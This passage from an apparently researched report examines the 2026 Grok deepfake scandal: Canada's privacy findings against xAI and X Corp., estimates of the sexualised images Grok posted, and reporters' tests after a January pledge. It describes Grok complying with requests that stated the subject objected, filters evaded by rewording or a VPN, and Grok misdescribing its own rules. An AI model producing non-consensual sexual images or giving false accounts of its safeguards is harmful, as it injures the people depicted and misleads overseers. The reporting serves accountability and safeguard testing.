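### Consent, and who is responsible for an image

PIPEDA requires a business to have people's knowledge and consent before it collects, uses or discloses information about them. The Office found that sexualised deepfakes require express consent, meaning that the person has said yes. Sexual information is sensitive, people who post holiday photographs don't expect a stranger to turn them into sexual images, and the person depicted can lose a job or be blackmailed. Neither company had any process for obtaining consent, so the Office's decision that the duty fell on the companies and not on their users was nearly enough to establish a breach.

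The companies therefore contested that decision. xAI argued that users bear primary responsibility, and that when Grok makes an image, the person who typed the prompt, not xAI, collects and uses the information. Both companies also argued that PIPEDA did not require them to get consent, because people use the tools for "personal" and "artistic" purposes. The Office replied that the companies' own purposes are commercial, and pointed to their privacy policies. In its policy, xAI tells users that it may collect the pictures and other material they put into Grok, as well as Grok's outputs, to provide its service. This made it hard for xAI to deny that it was collecting information.

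The companies' argument would be stronger if Grok were photo-editing software for a home computer. A firm that sells such software never sees the pictures, so it would be strange to make it ask the people in them for permission. But Grok's users send their pictures to the companies, and xAI's model makes the new ones. The argument is weakest for @Grok, the version that caused most of the trouble, because xAI's own account also publishes the pictures. Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, concludes from the decision that companies that build and sell AI systems in Canada may have to answer for foreseeable misuse as well as for the uses they intended.

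### Whether the purpose was appropriate

Under PIPEDA, even a business that has consent must have a purpose that a reasonable person would find appropriate. The companies replied that they had never intended to generate sexualised deepfakes. xAI said its purpose was to provide AI services, and X Corp. said its purpose was to connect users, advertisers, creators and businesses.

The Office accepted that both companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image generator, but not one that allows non-consensual sexualised deepfakes. It judged Grok by what people could do with it, regardless of what the companies intended. This is the main point of disagreement. The companies regard abusive images as misuse of a proper service and think it is enough to take reasonable steps against them, while the Office considers that they should not have launched a service that could readily produce such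 images.

The Office then asked whether the companies could have achieved the same ends with less intrusion and at comparable cost. It thought they could probably have prevented the harm and kept the tool by adding robust safeguards before launch. The Office gives no cost figures, and a filter that reliably catches reworded requests may be more expensive to build than it assumed. However, xAI later added several safeguards within weeks while keeping Grok Imagine running, which partly supports the Office's view.

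The Office conceded that it may be impractical to verify the consent of everyone who appears in a picture on a large social network or a free chatbot. But it held that the companies could not use this difficulty as an excuse, because they had created it by the way they designed and released their products. If they cannot check consent, they have to stop the tool from making sexualised deepfakes. Whether the companies were obeying the law therefore depended largely on how well xAI's filters worked.

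### The late assessments and the ten-day delay

In a privacy impact assessment, an organisation sets out how a product could harm people's privacy and what it will do about those harms, ideally before launch. Samra points out that PIPEDA does not expressly require one. The Office treated the companies' poor assessments as evidence that they had launched the tool without properly considering the risks, rather than as a separate breach.

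X Corp. had assessed Aurora, the December 2024 image model, but did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, about eight months after xAI released it and more than two months after the abuse became news. In the update, X Corp. claimed that the events of late December showed the "effectiveness" of its incident response procedure. The Office disagreed. The claim is strange given how publicly the safeguards failed, even if X did then remove many posts.

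xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It replied that the account involved no new processing of data and was only "an alternative means of access" to services that already existed. The Office agreed about the processing. It answered that the effect on privacy is quite different when the result appears in a thread that anyone can read. The Office has the better of this argument. Publication was a large part of the harm in December, and the public threads are where other users saw the requests and joined in.

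xAI had in fact foreseen the general danger. Its assessment mentions photorealistic images for sexual exploitation and blackmail. As a precaution, besides its other safeguards, xAI limited how many requests people could make without logging in, so that anyone who wanted to abuse Grok at length would need an account that xAI could shut down. It rated the risk of occasional sexualised deepfakes as "low". According to the Office, it did not consider what would happen if large numbers of people made them and the safeguards were too weak. A limit for people without accounts is not much help when the people doing it are logged in, as they were on X.

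The Office also found that the companies acted too slowly. They learned of the problem on 28 December, but xAI did not introduce the first technical blocks until 8 January, eleven days later. Blocks on Grok on X and Standalone Grok followed six days after that. The companies replied that they had responded at once, with the crisis protocol and the sweeps, and X Corp.'s updated assessment refers to "swift action". Nobody disputes the dates, but the companies counted the days until they began removing images, while the Office counted the days until the companies tried to stop Grok from making them. It is hard to see why xAI could not have switched off image editing on the @Grok account at the end of December while it worked on a filter.

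### The five recommendations and the refusal to suspend Grok Imagine

The Office made five recommendations. The companies rejected its conclusions but agreed to four of them.

| Recommendation | Deadline | The companies' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies can demonstrate that their safeguards are sufficient | Immediately | Refused |
| Set up a formal process for anticipating privacy problems with image tools and other new products, beyond sexualised deepfakes | Six months | Agreed. The companies said that they already had such processes and would report on improvements |
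| Give the Office an independent audit of the safeguards on all three versions of Grok, with statistics on how well they work | Every year until the issue is fully resolved | Agreed |
| Document regular monitoring for deepfakes that get past the safeguards, and not only after an incident | Six months | Agreed |
| Report progress on clearer warnings for users, and on better audits, privacy assessments and evaluations before release | Three months | Agreed |

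Dufresne told reporters the first recommendation was a way to "press pause", according to CFJC Today's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). A suspension would have stopped the harm and given the companies a reason to fix the problem quickly. The companies answered that a suspension was not warranted given the measures they had already taken. "I can't force them to do it," Dufresne said. xAI did not respond when The Canadian Press asked for comment that day.

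The recommendation would have required the companies to prove their safeguards before turning Grok Imagine back on. Because they refused it, people can keep using Grok Imagine while the companies collect the proof. The audits are annual, so the first may not reach the Office until the middle of 2027.

The companies also promised to send the Office quarterly reports. These are supposed to explain, with statistics and supporting evidence, what the companies have done to make the safeguards more effective, how well they remove abusive content and deal with complaints, and how far they have got with the other recommendations. According to the Office's news release, the reports and audits are to continue until the companies have fully resolved the issue. This commitment is better than anything in the January pledge because it obliges the companies to produce the kind of numbers that X Corp. left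 out in March. xAI told the Office that it had no reliable counting method for Standalone Grok, so it will have to find one first.

The Office concluded that the complaints were "well-founded", meaning that the companies had broken the law and that the matter was not resolved. It called the new safeguards encouraging but noted that the companies had largely described what the safeguards would do in the future. They "will improve" xAI's ability to detect problems, and xAI "aims to improve" prevention over time. The Office emphasised those words when it quoted them.

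Dufresne was fairly positive about other aspects of the companies' conduct. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that he spoke of "good collaboration" with xAI at the press conference where he said the company was still breaking the law. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot*, Dufresne (2026) called the companies' commitments "an important outcome for Canadians", but added that they should have put the measures in place at the outset.

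Dufresne cannot issue binding orders or fines. If the reports do not satisfy him, he can only go to the Federal Court. Bryant recounts that he told reporters this was lengthy and expensive. Dufresne argued that the lack of penalties may give companies a reason not to comply. The Grok case fits his argument reasonably well, because the companies accepted the recommendations that call for processes and paperwork but refused the one that would have stopped them from using their product.

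### What has happened since June

By early December 2026, no quarterly report, audit or court application in the case appeared to have become public. This is weak evidence that the companies have broken their promises, because they agreed to send the reports to the Office, which has not committed to publishing them. If the deadlines ran from 11 June, the three-month progress report was due around 11 September, probably along with the first quarterly report, and the six-month documents are due around 11 December.

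The Canadian government introduced a new privacy bill, C-36, the week after Dufresne published his findings. According to the Government of Canada (2026), the bill would let a regulator issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 per cent of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious offences, fines could reach 25 million dollars or 5 per cent. Dufresne had asked for powers like these, but CFJC Today reported that they would go to a new body, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission.

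The bill is unlikely to affect the Grok case soon. It was still before Parliament in mid-September, according to *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026). BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”* reported that the new commission could take up to 18 months to set up after the bill becomes law, and that officials said Dufresne's office and PIPEDA would keep their role in the meantime. Until then, Dufresne would need a court to make xAI suspend Grok Imagine.

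## Counts of the images Grok posted on X

In January 2026 several outside groups collected and counted the @Grok account's public images. Their figures are more informative than X Corp.'s claim to have halved violations, because the groups specified what they counted and over which days. But the figures cover only the @Grok account, and most describe the surge in images rather than what happened after the companies acted.

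Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of these, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. On 22 January, the day the article appeared, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, estimated that Grok had generated about three million sexualised images of men, women and children over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

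Two smaller counts came out earlier in the month. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analysed 20,000 of the account's images for AI Forensics. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed the account for 24 hours, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

| Count | Period | Images examined | What counted as sexualised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
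| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January for the total, 1 to 7 January for the content | 525,000 | Images containing a woman that an AI model rated as sexual | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 | Photorealistic images of anyone in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or showing sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
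| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, with no filter on content | Anyone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini | 53%, with no estimate of the total |
| Oh | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Not stated | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour; 85% of Grok's images overall |

Oh found the highest share of sexualised images but not the highest number. Oh's rate of 6,700 an hour is about 160,000 a day, whereas CCDH's estimate averages about 273,000 a day. If 85 per cent of the images that day were sexualised, Oh saw roughly 190,000 images in total, well under half the daily average in the Times data. Traffic may have dropped by then, but it is more likely that Oh's collection missed many of the posts. Even so, Oh's hourly figure for Grok was far higher than the average of 79 for the other five leading websites for such images.

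An earlier estimate by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, was lower still. It identified about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to the newsletter Indicator, compared with CCDH's average of 190 a minute. Copyleaks called its figure conservative and applied it only to the images it had observed, so it is best read as a minimum.

In the Times data, Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and about 14 times as many in the next nine. The number reached nearly 600,000 a day, according to a caption in an Australian reprint of the article, *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. Conger and colleagues link the jump to Musk, who shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. The timing fits his post better than the release of the "Edit Image" button a week earlier, although the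 trend was already growing before he posted.

### Why the two main estimates differ by more than a million

The number of images is not the reason. CCDH worked from a total of about 4.6 million and the Times from 4.4 million, and CCDH's period was two days longer. At the average rate of late December, two more days would add some 70,000 images. Rounding or a different data supplier probably accounts for the rest. (The Times bought or borrowed no data from X itself; it used Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts.)

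The main difference is between the Times's 41 per cent and CCDH's 65 per cent, and part of it comes from whom they counted. The Times counted only images of women, while CCDH included men and children. As a rough guide, 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample appeared to be women. If the same was true of CCDH's three million images, about 2.4 million showed women. That would explain roughly half the gap and leave about 600,000 images unexplained.

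The rest probably comes from how each group classified the pictures. CCDH's definition covers any photorealistic picture of someone in swimwear, whatever the pose. The Times used two AI models, one to find images containing women and another to classify images as sexual or not. Its article links to Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects matching a description, and to OpenAI's moderation service, which rates content for sexual material among other things. Such a service may well not flag an ordinary picture of a woman in a bikini. An image also counted only if both models flagged it, so a miss by either one lowered the total. The journalists then checked a selection by hand.

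Conger and colleagues describe their figure as conservative, so it can reasonably be read as "at least 1.8 million". CCDH's three million is a middle estimate under a broad definition. Its sample was large enough to keep the 95 per cent margin of error to about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images. Classification mistakes could matter much more. If CCDH's software wrongly labelled one image in 20 as sexualised, the estimate would be about 230,000 too high.

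CCDH is not a neutral party, because Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X, and his appeal against the dismissal was pending in January. But the Times used its own data and a narrower definition and reached a total of the same order of magnitude, and Bouchaud's 53 per cent lies between the CCDH and Times shares. CCDH's definition also matches the January pledge more closely, since the pledge included a ban on revealing clothing. The Times figure is safer to cite for the number of sexual images of women Grok posted.

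### The estimate of 23,000 images of children

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children among its 20,000 and scaled this up to 23,338. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the figures, which are enough to repeat the calculation. CCDH gave the total number of images only as 4.6 million, but its other estimate reveals the unrounded number:

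- The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images of all kinds, which CCDH scaled up to 3,002,712. Dividing the second number by the first gives 231.07, so each sampled image stands for about 231 images on X.
- Multiplying 231.07 by the 20,000 images in the sample gives a total of about 4.62 million.
- Multiplying 231.07 by 101 gives 23,338.

The arithmetic is right, but the sample is too small to justify the estimate's last digits. When something is rare, the number found in a random sample varies by roughly its square root, which here is about 10. A 95 per cent range extends about twice that far in each direction, from 81 to 121 images, which scales up to roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images on X. The often repeated rate of one image every 41 seconds is the same estimate spread evenly over 11 days, so it is equally uncertain.

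That range accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't account for mistakes in judging who is a child, each of which moves the estimate by 231 images. CCDH counted people who were "clearly under the age of 18", according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, which should have left out many older teenagers. It used AI to help sort the images, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), and a spokesperson said the sample was "manually reviewed", according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. CCDH also took steps to avoid looking at illegal material, so its staff may not have checked the worst images as closely as the others.

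Bouchaud's sample offers a partial check and gives a lower figure. Google's Gemini model classified 2 per cent of the images, about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or under. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found that 30 showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. Scaled up in the same way, 30 in 20,000 would mean about 7,000 such images on X.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference between 30 and 101. Bouchaud considered only clothing, whereas CCDH also counted sexual poses and fluids, and Gemini may have mistaken some teenagers for adults. Most of Bouchaud's period was also before the surge. The collection was not a random sample, so the 7,000 is only a rough comparison. Still, both samples suggest there were thousands of such images in less than two weeks. CCDH's higher figure is plausible, but less certain than such a precise number implies.

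CCDH's definition includes swimwear, and a picture of a child in a bikini is not illegal everywhere, so the 23,000 is also not a count of child sexual abuse material. Because the definition includes swimwear, the estimate does not refute Musk's denial about "naked" images of minors either.

CCDH checked its sample again on 15 January, the day after the pledge, and found that 29 per cent of the images of children, or about 29 of the 101, were still on X. If the sample was typical, between 4,500 and 9,000 such images were still up. Engadget adds that in some cases the picture still opened at its direct web address after X had removed the post.

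### The fall by mid-January

In AI Forensics' first sample of images posted by the @Grok account, reported in *Grok Unleashed*, about half showed people in minimal attire. Two weeks later, on 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10 per cent, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). This is the best public evidence that the measures on X had an effect, because it compares the same account at two dates and comes from an outside organisation with no reason to favour xAI.

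The brief does not give the size of the second sample or describe how AI Forensics collected it. The size matters little for a drop this large, because even with only 300 images, a share of 10 per cent would be uncertain by three or four points, far less than the gap between 10 and 50. The method matters more. In the first round, Bouchaud used Gemini to classify the images and confirmed the shares by examining 100 of them, which would catch a large error but not one of five or ten points. If AI Forensics used the same procedure both times, such errors would largely cancel out in the comparison.

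The dates don't fit X's account of events well, because the fall had already happened when X announced the editing block in its pledge on the evening of 14 January, US time. The most likely causes are the filter and paywall that the companies introduced on 8 January, perhaps along with improvements in the following days. This supports what xAI later told the Canadian investigators about blocking requests to @Grok on 8 January. Paying users could reportedly still get past the filter on 9 January, so xAI probably strengthened it over the next few days.

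Conger and colleagues reported that by 22 January, after the pledge, Grok was largely ignoring requests to put women in bikinis but was still producing pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They did not give a count. A picture of someone in a one-piece swimsuit is sexualised under CCDH's definition, while Bouchaud's examples of minimal attire are underwear and bikinis. If users had switched to requesting clothing Grok still allowed, a later count could show a large or modest fall depending on the definition used.

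### Separating the paywall from the filters

AI Forensics measured the share of images rather than the number. This helps distinguish the filter's effect from the paywall's, because a paywall could leave the share unchanged.

The main clue to how the paywall affected the number of images is the share made by verified accounts, most of which pay X for the badge. That share rose from 22 per cent before the paywall to virtually all afterwards. If verified users had continued at the same rate and everyone else had stopped, the number of images would have fallen by 78 per cent. Conger and colleagues confirm that the number fell significantly after 8 January.

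An invented example shows how the paywall and the filter combine. Suppose @Grok was posting 1,000 images in a given period, 500 of them showing people in minimal attire. The paywall reduces the total to 220 and, if paying users want the same things as everyone else, the minimal-attire images to 110. If the filter then lowers their share from half to a tenth, about 22 remain. That is a fall of roughly 96 per cent, due more to the paywall than to the filter. The true figures will differ, since some people presumably subscribed to continue and others lost interest.

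The example assumes that paying users had the same habits as other users, and AI Forensics published no figures on this. If the paywall alone had cut the share from 50 to 10 per cent, the share before the paywall would have been 10 per cent for verified accounts and about 61 per cent for all others. A gap that wide is possible but would be surprising.

A change in what people asked for is harder to rule out. By 13 January the images were an international scandal, Musk had threatened users with consequences, and X had payment details for nearly everyone who could still make a request, so some users must have stopped asking. The count covers only finished images, so it can't separate requests Grok refused from requests users never made.

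To separate the two, a researcher would need to know how many requests to undress someone Grok received and how many it refused. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok and found that at least a quarter asked for an image, but did not report how often Grok refused. Still, the size and speed of the fall, together with the refusals that the Times saw later in the month, make it likely that the filter caused a good part of the fall. AI Forensics concludes that X "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". That describes the paywall fairly, but its own figures suggest that xAI had also reduced the capability on this one account.

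### Consent, victims and private use

None of these studies measured consent. CCDH did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell an edited photograph from a picture of an invented person, or know whether the original was already sexualised, as The Independent explains. The counts include images of people in swimwear and of people who may not exist, so they do not establish that Grok posted millions of explicit deepfakes of real people. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) nevertheless describes all three million as non-consensual, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opens its findings by citing news reports of "millions of sexually explicit deepfakes of real and identifiable individuals".

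Even so, most of the people pictured had probably not consented. Bouchaud found that 95 per cent of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies, and that in 97.5 per cent of those the user was replying to somebody else. Many of these posts were ordinary questions, not requests for pictures. But words for women and clothing were prominent in the image requests, which is hard to explain if people were mostly editing pictures of themselves. The number of non-consensual images was therefore probably very large, though nobody has counted them.

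The number of victims is unknown too. One person can appear in many images, especially when several users in a thread request edits. The Star describes a 23-year-old student whose photograph two strangers altered one after the other. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from requests by about 8,500 users. Only 6 per cent of the images showed public figures, so most of the people in them were probably private individuals or minor influencers.

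The definitions also leave out some abuse. AI Forensics argues that editing a Muslim woman's hijab out of a picture can violate her in much the same way as putting another woman in a bikini. Such an image would not count as sexualised in any of the four studies, and it could easily get past a filter trained to look for bare skin.

The most serious gap in the counts is images made privately. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "pretty leaky", and people @Grok turned away could make the same picture with the "Edit Image" button, in the chat window on X or on Grok.com. Each switch would lower the public counts without reducing the number of images made. AI Forensics also found far more explicit material made with Grok Imagine when it recorded the fall on X. Its figures are good evidence that fewer of these pictures were appearing in public threads, which spared many women public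 humiliation, but they cannot show that people were making fewer overall.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of @Grok's images from later in 2026. The most recent public sample is AI Forensics' sample from 13 and 14 January, taken before or just as X announced its pledge.

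## Reporters' tests of Grok after the pledge

Public counts miss most of what people make in Grok on X and Standalone Grok. The main evidence about those versions comes from news organisations. Several tested Grok in the weeks after the January pledge, mostly with photographs of their own reporters, and found that it still put real people into revealing clothing and sexual poses, usually without much resistance. Such tests can show whether a block was working, and the largest included enough requests to estimate roughly how often it worked, but they can't show how many such pictures other users were making.

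### The Reuters test

On 3 February 2026, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* described a test by nine of the agency's reporters. According to a fuller version in The Independent, *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, six men and three women in the US and the UK uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to turn them into sexually provocative or humiliating pictures. They invented a background for each photograph, telling Grok that the person in it was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not agreed to the edit, and sometimes that this person was shy about their body or had survived abuse.

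The reporters made 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of them (82 per cent). They made another 43 requests on 27 and 28 January, and Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of them (67 per cent).

In 31 of the 45 first-round requests that Grok met, the reporter had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, the reporter had said that the picture would be used to degrade them. Reuters did not publish how many requests carried each warning, so its figures don't show whether the warnings made any difference. But only ten first-round requests failed, so it is possible to work out the minimum rate at which Grok complied. Even if all ten carried the warning about vulnerability, Grok met 31 of 41 such requests, or 76 per cent. The same calculation for the warning about degradation gives 17 of 27, or 63 per cent. The real rates were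 probably higher. In one conversation, Grok kept making pictures of a man after the reporter wrote that the man had seen them and was crying.

These results fit badly with the companies' account of December, in which "adversarial users" had got past the safeguards with harmless-looking wording. The reporters, by contrast, stated explicitly that the person objected, which gave any filter on the request far more information than it would have in most real cases.

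Across both rounds, 24 of the 98 requests failed, but Grok replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven of these cases. In the others it gave no answer or a generic error message, or it returned a picture of somebody else, apparently an invented person. Swapping in an invented person might be a deliberate safeguard, but some of the errors may have been ordinary technical faults. The safeguards therefore stopped between 7 and 24 per cent of the requests.

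The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any. Their results cover the swimwear and suggestive poses that made up much of the December surge in images, but do not show how Grok would have responded to more explicit requests.

Reuters also did not say which version of Grok its reporters used. It contrasted "the chatbot" with Grok's public account, which was no longer producing as many images as before, so the reporters presumably used Grok on X, Standalone Grok or both. The pledge's editing block covered only the @Grok account, so the pictures the reporters obtained did not necessarily break a public promise.

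### The fall from 82 to 67 per cent

The second round began after Reuters had asked the companies for comment, so xAI could have tightened the filter between rounds. Neither company answered questions about changes, and Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness.

Randomness is a live possibility. If nothing about Grok had changed, the best estimate of its underlying rate would be the combined one, 74 of 98, or 75.5 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two rounds of this size typically varies by chance, would then be:

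√(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) ≈ 0.088, or 8.8 percentage points

The observed gap is 14.4 points, or about 1.64 standard errors, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10. If Grok had not changed, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about one time in ten. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a p-value of about 0.15. Researchers usually treat a difference as established only when the p-value is below 0.05.

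The two rounds of tests were too small to show whether Grok had changed. The 95 per cent range for the change runs from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3, so a substantial improvement is quite possible.

The calculation also treats the 98 requests as independent, but some were follow-ups in the same conversation, and a chatbot that has just made one such picture seems likely to make the next. The evidence for an improvement is therefore weaker than the p-value suggests. A different mix of requests in the second round could also have changed the rate.

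Another problem is that the first round started on 14 January, the day of the announcement. The Independent says the testing took place after X announced its restrictions, which leaves only the last hours of that day in the US and almost none of it in Britain. If any requests came earlier, or if xAI was still switching the block on, part of the 82 per cent describes Grok as it was before the pledge.

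The second round does not have this problem and is more damaging. It began 13 days after the pledge, and Grok still met two thirds of the 43 requests. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate was probably between 52 and 80 per cent. A filter that stopped nine in ten such requests would have let through about four.

### ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama

The reporters put identical or nearly identical requests to three rivals: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce any images and typically generated a warning about non-consensual content, according to The Independent.

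A filter strict enough to stop these requests would hardly have affected innocent users, because they very rarely mention that the person in the photograph objects. The rivals' refusals suggest that such requests were easy to catch in January 2026, and that xAI either had not tried to catch them in the version the reporters used or had tried and done it badly. The refusals also lend some support to the Canadian finding that xAI could have offered an image tool with better safeguards at a comparable cost.

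The comparison is limited because Reuters did not say how many requests it tried on each rival, and openly abusive requests are an easy test to pass. The three rivals might have done much worse if the reporters had disguised what they wanted.

Meta told the reporters its tools would not comply with requests for non-consensual intimate images, and OpenAI said it had safeguards and was monitoring use closely. Alphabet did not reply. xAI repeatedly sent the boilerplate message "Legacy Media Lies".

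### Smaller tests

Other outlets made fewer requests and published no success rates, but they did identify the versions of Grok they used.

The technology site The Verge tested Grok in the UK immediately after the pledge (TechSpot, 2026). Some weeks later it ran another test, in which a male reporter used pictures of himself, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026). The Washington Times checked Grok the day after the pledge (Matthews, 2026). The most informative of the smaller tests, in CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026), used a photograph of a reporter who had agreed to it.

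| Test | Date | Version of Grok | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Times, in Matthews | 15 January | "Edit Image" button on X, without a subscription | Editing still worked. The report does not describe a request for revealing clothing |
| The Verge, in TechSpot | By 15 January | X and Grok apps or websites, with free accounts, in the UK | Undressed women and put them in sexualised poses, often after a change of wording. Also put men in bikinis |
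| CBS News | 26 January | Grok on X for verified users, and the free standalone app | Put the reporter in see-through swimwear |
| The Verge, in Engadget | Published after 22 January | Grok on X, the standalone app and Grok.com, all free | Undressed the reporter and put him in sexual poses. Blurred some of the pictures |

CBS News tested Grok from a device in the UK and also used a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, to test it as if from Belgium and the US. Grok complied in each case. The British result is the most awkward for X because its geoblock covered the UK, where, according to TechSpot, users who requested such pictures received a message that Grok could not generate them. Grok therefore refused some British requests and fulfilled others, and The Verge's experience suggests that the outcome often depended on the wording.

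The CBS reporter had consented, so the test did not produce a non-consensual image, but Grok had no way to detect that consent. Its reply to the journalists was that it treated the edit as fiction because the person was unknown to it. Grok's accounts of its own behaviour are poor evidence of xAI's rules, as its December apology showed. If the reply did reflect a real rule, that rule would protect public figures, but it would protect private people only if Grok could trace their photograph to their own public posts.

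In The Verge's second test, the website did not require an account, which undercuts the limit on anonymous use that xAI had cited as a precaution in its privacy assessment. The reporter also received explicit anatomical detail that he had not requested. The Reuters results contained no full nudity, but this is only limited reassurance because users could apparently get more than they asked for.

Engadget suggested that xAI might by then have stopped Grok from undressing women but not men. This could happen if engineers trained a filter mainly on the December images, most of which showed women. If Grok did treat the sexes differently, Reuters' overall rates may overstate how often it would have undressed a woman, because six of the nine reporters were men and Reuters did not break down the results by sex. The rates did not come from men alone, however, since at least one of the pictures Reuters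 described showed a woman.

### The conflict over 14 January

xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that on 14 January it extended the @Grok account's block on sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people to Grok on X and Standalone Grok. Read literally, this cannot be squared with the tests. Reporters were getting such pictures from both versions on 15 January and again on 26 January. The Office didn't take the claim at face value either. It noted that, after the January measures, people could still generate and share non-consensual sexualised deepfakes on X.

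An uneven rollout, the most innocent explanation, could account for The Verge's first test and some of the first Reuters round, but not for the results of 26 to 28 January, nearly two weeks after the change. Companies often introduce changes in stages, and a filter that xAI switched on late on 14 January might well have taken a day or two to reach everyone. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, wrote that the changes reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the assistant on X, and that on the morning of 15 January people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make pictures of real people in swimwear.

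xAI may have meant a narrower kind of image. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes sexualised deepfakes in its findings as showing people in "sexually explicit situations". If xAI used the term in that sense, a picture of someone in a bikini would fall outside the block, and so might most of what the Reuters reporters obtained. The block would miss still more images if xAI applied the word "identifiable" only to people whom Grok could recognise.

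A narrow definition probably explains some of the results, but not all. On the day that xAI says it extended the block, X used bikinis as its example of what the @Grok account would no longer do, so the companies knew that swimwear was part of the complaint. Some of the pictures were also explicit by any definition. Futurism (2026) listed reports from WIRED, Bellingcat and The Verge that Standalone Grok was still producing photorealistic nudes of real people on 15 January. A slow rollout might explain those, but The Verge's second test came later and also produced explicit material.

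The remaining possibility is that xAI did introduce filters on 14 January but they often failed. Several test results suggest a working but weak safeguard: the refusal message in the UK, the seven clear refusals to Reuters reporters, and the blurring of some pictures in The Verge's second test. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the company GetReal Security, told the news agency AFP in January that X's "half measures" were "being easily circumvented", according to SpaceDaily. The Reuters reporters often got the images they requested without having to circumvent any safeguard.

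The most likely explanation seems to be that the filters were weak and aimed at a narrower range of pictures than the public had been led to expect. If so, the date xAI gave was roughly right, but its description of the effect was badly wrong.

The claim that xAI applied the same measures everywhere is harder to believe. When AI Forensics recorded the sharp fall in revealing images from the @Grok account, Standalone Grok was still producing far more explicit ones. Bouchaud reported the same contrast after using Grok directly. According to Matthews, Bouchaud told WIRED that Grok.com would edit an uploaded photograph to put the person in a bikini, and would generate nudity in ways that Grok on X would not. If xAI had protected all three versions equally, a researcher trying them within days of each other should not have seen such a difference.

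xAI's later work points the same way. It would have had little reason to improve its detection of clothing requests by June if the January block had been catching them.

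## Material found on X and Grok.com from January to June 2026

AI Forensics in January, NBC News in the spring and WIRED in June looked for Grok pictures that users had already posted or shared by link. All three found sexual material from Grok online after the January pledge. Searches like these can show what Grok has made for other people, while reporters' own tests show only what it will make for them. The results are better evidence of what X and xAI were hosting than of what Grok was still generating.

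### Shared conversations in January

On 19 January, five days after the pledge, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations between users and Grok. The overwhelming majority contained nudity or people engaged in sexual activity. The conversations also included deepfakes of political figures and images of people the researchers suspected were minors. They probably came from Standalone Grok, since AI Forensics' summary of its update noted safeguards on X and problematic images on Grok's app and website.

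AI Forensics gave no percentage and did not explain how it had chosen the conversations. It noted that the "share" features of chatbots can leave a conversation indexed and open to anyone, even if the user never posts it on a social network. If AI Forensics found its 2,000 conversations that way, it saw only those that users had decided to share. Someone who asks Grok to brighten a holiday photograph has little reason to share the result, so the proportion of sexual material among all Grok conversations could be far lower than in this sample.

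Much of the material may also have been within xAI's rules, which allow Grok to show fictional adults nude. AI Forensics did not report how many of the conversations showed identifiable people. The researchers passed the suspected images of minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that reports child abuse material. Point de Contact is a "trusted flagger" under the EU's Digital Services Act, so online platforms must deal with its notices first. But AI Forensics wrote that the Act did not then cover Grok's website and apps. If that is right, xAI may have had no duty under the Act to give these notices priority. AI Forensics published its update the day after passing on the images, too soon to report whether xAI had taken them down.

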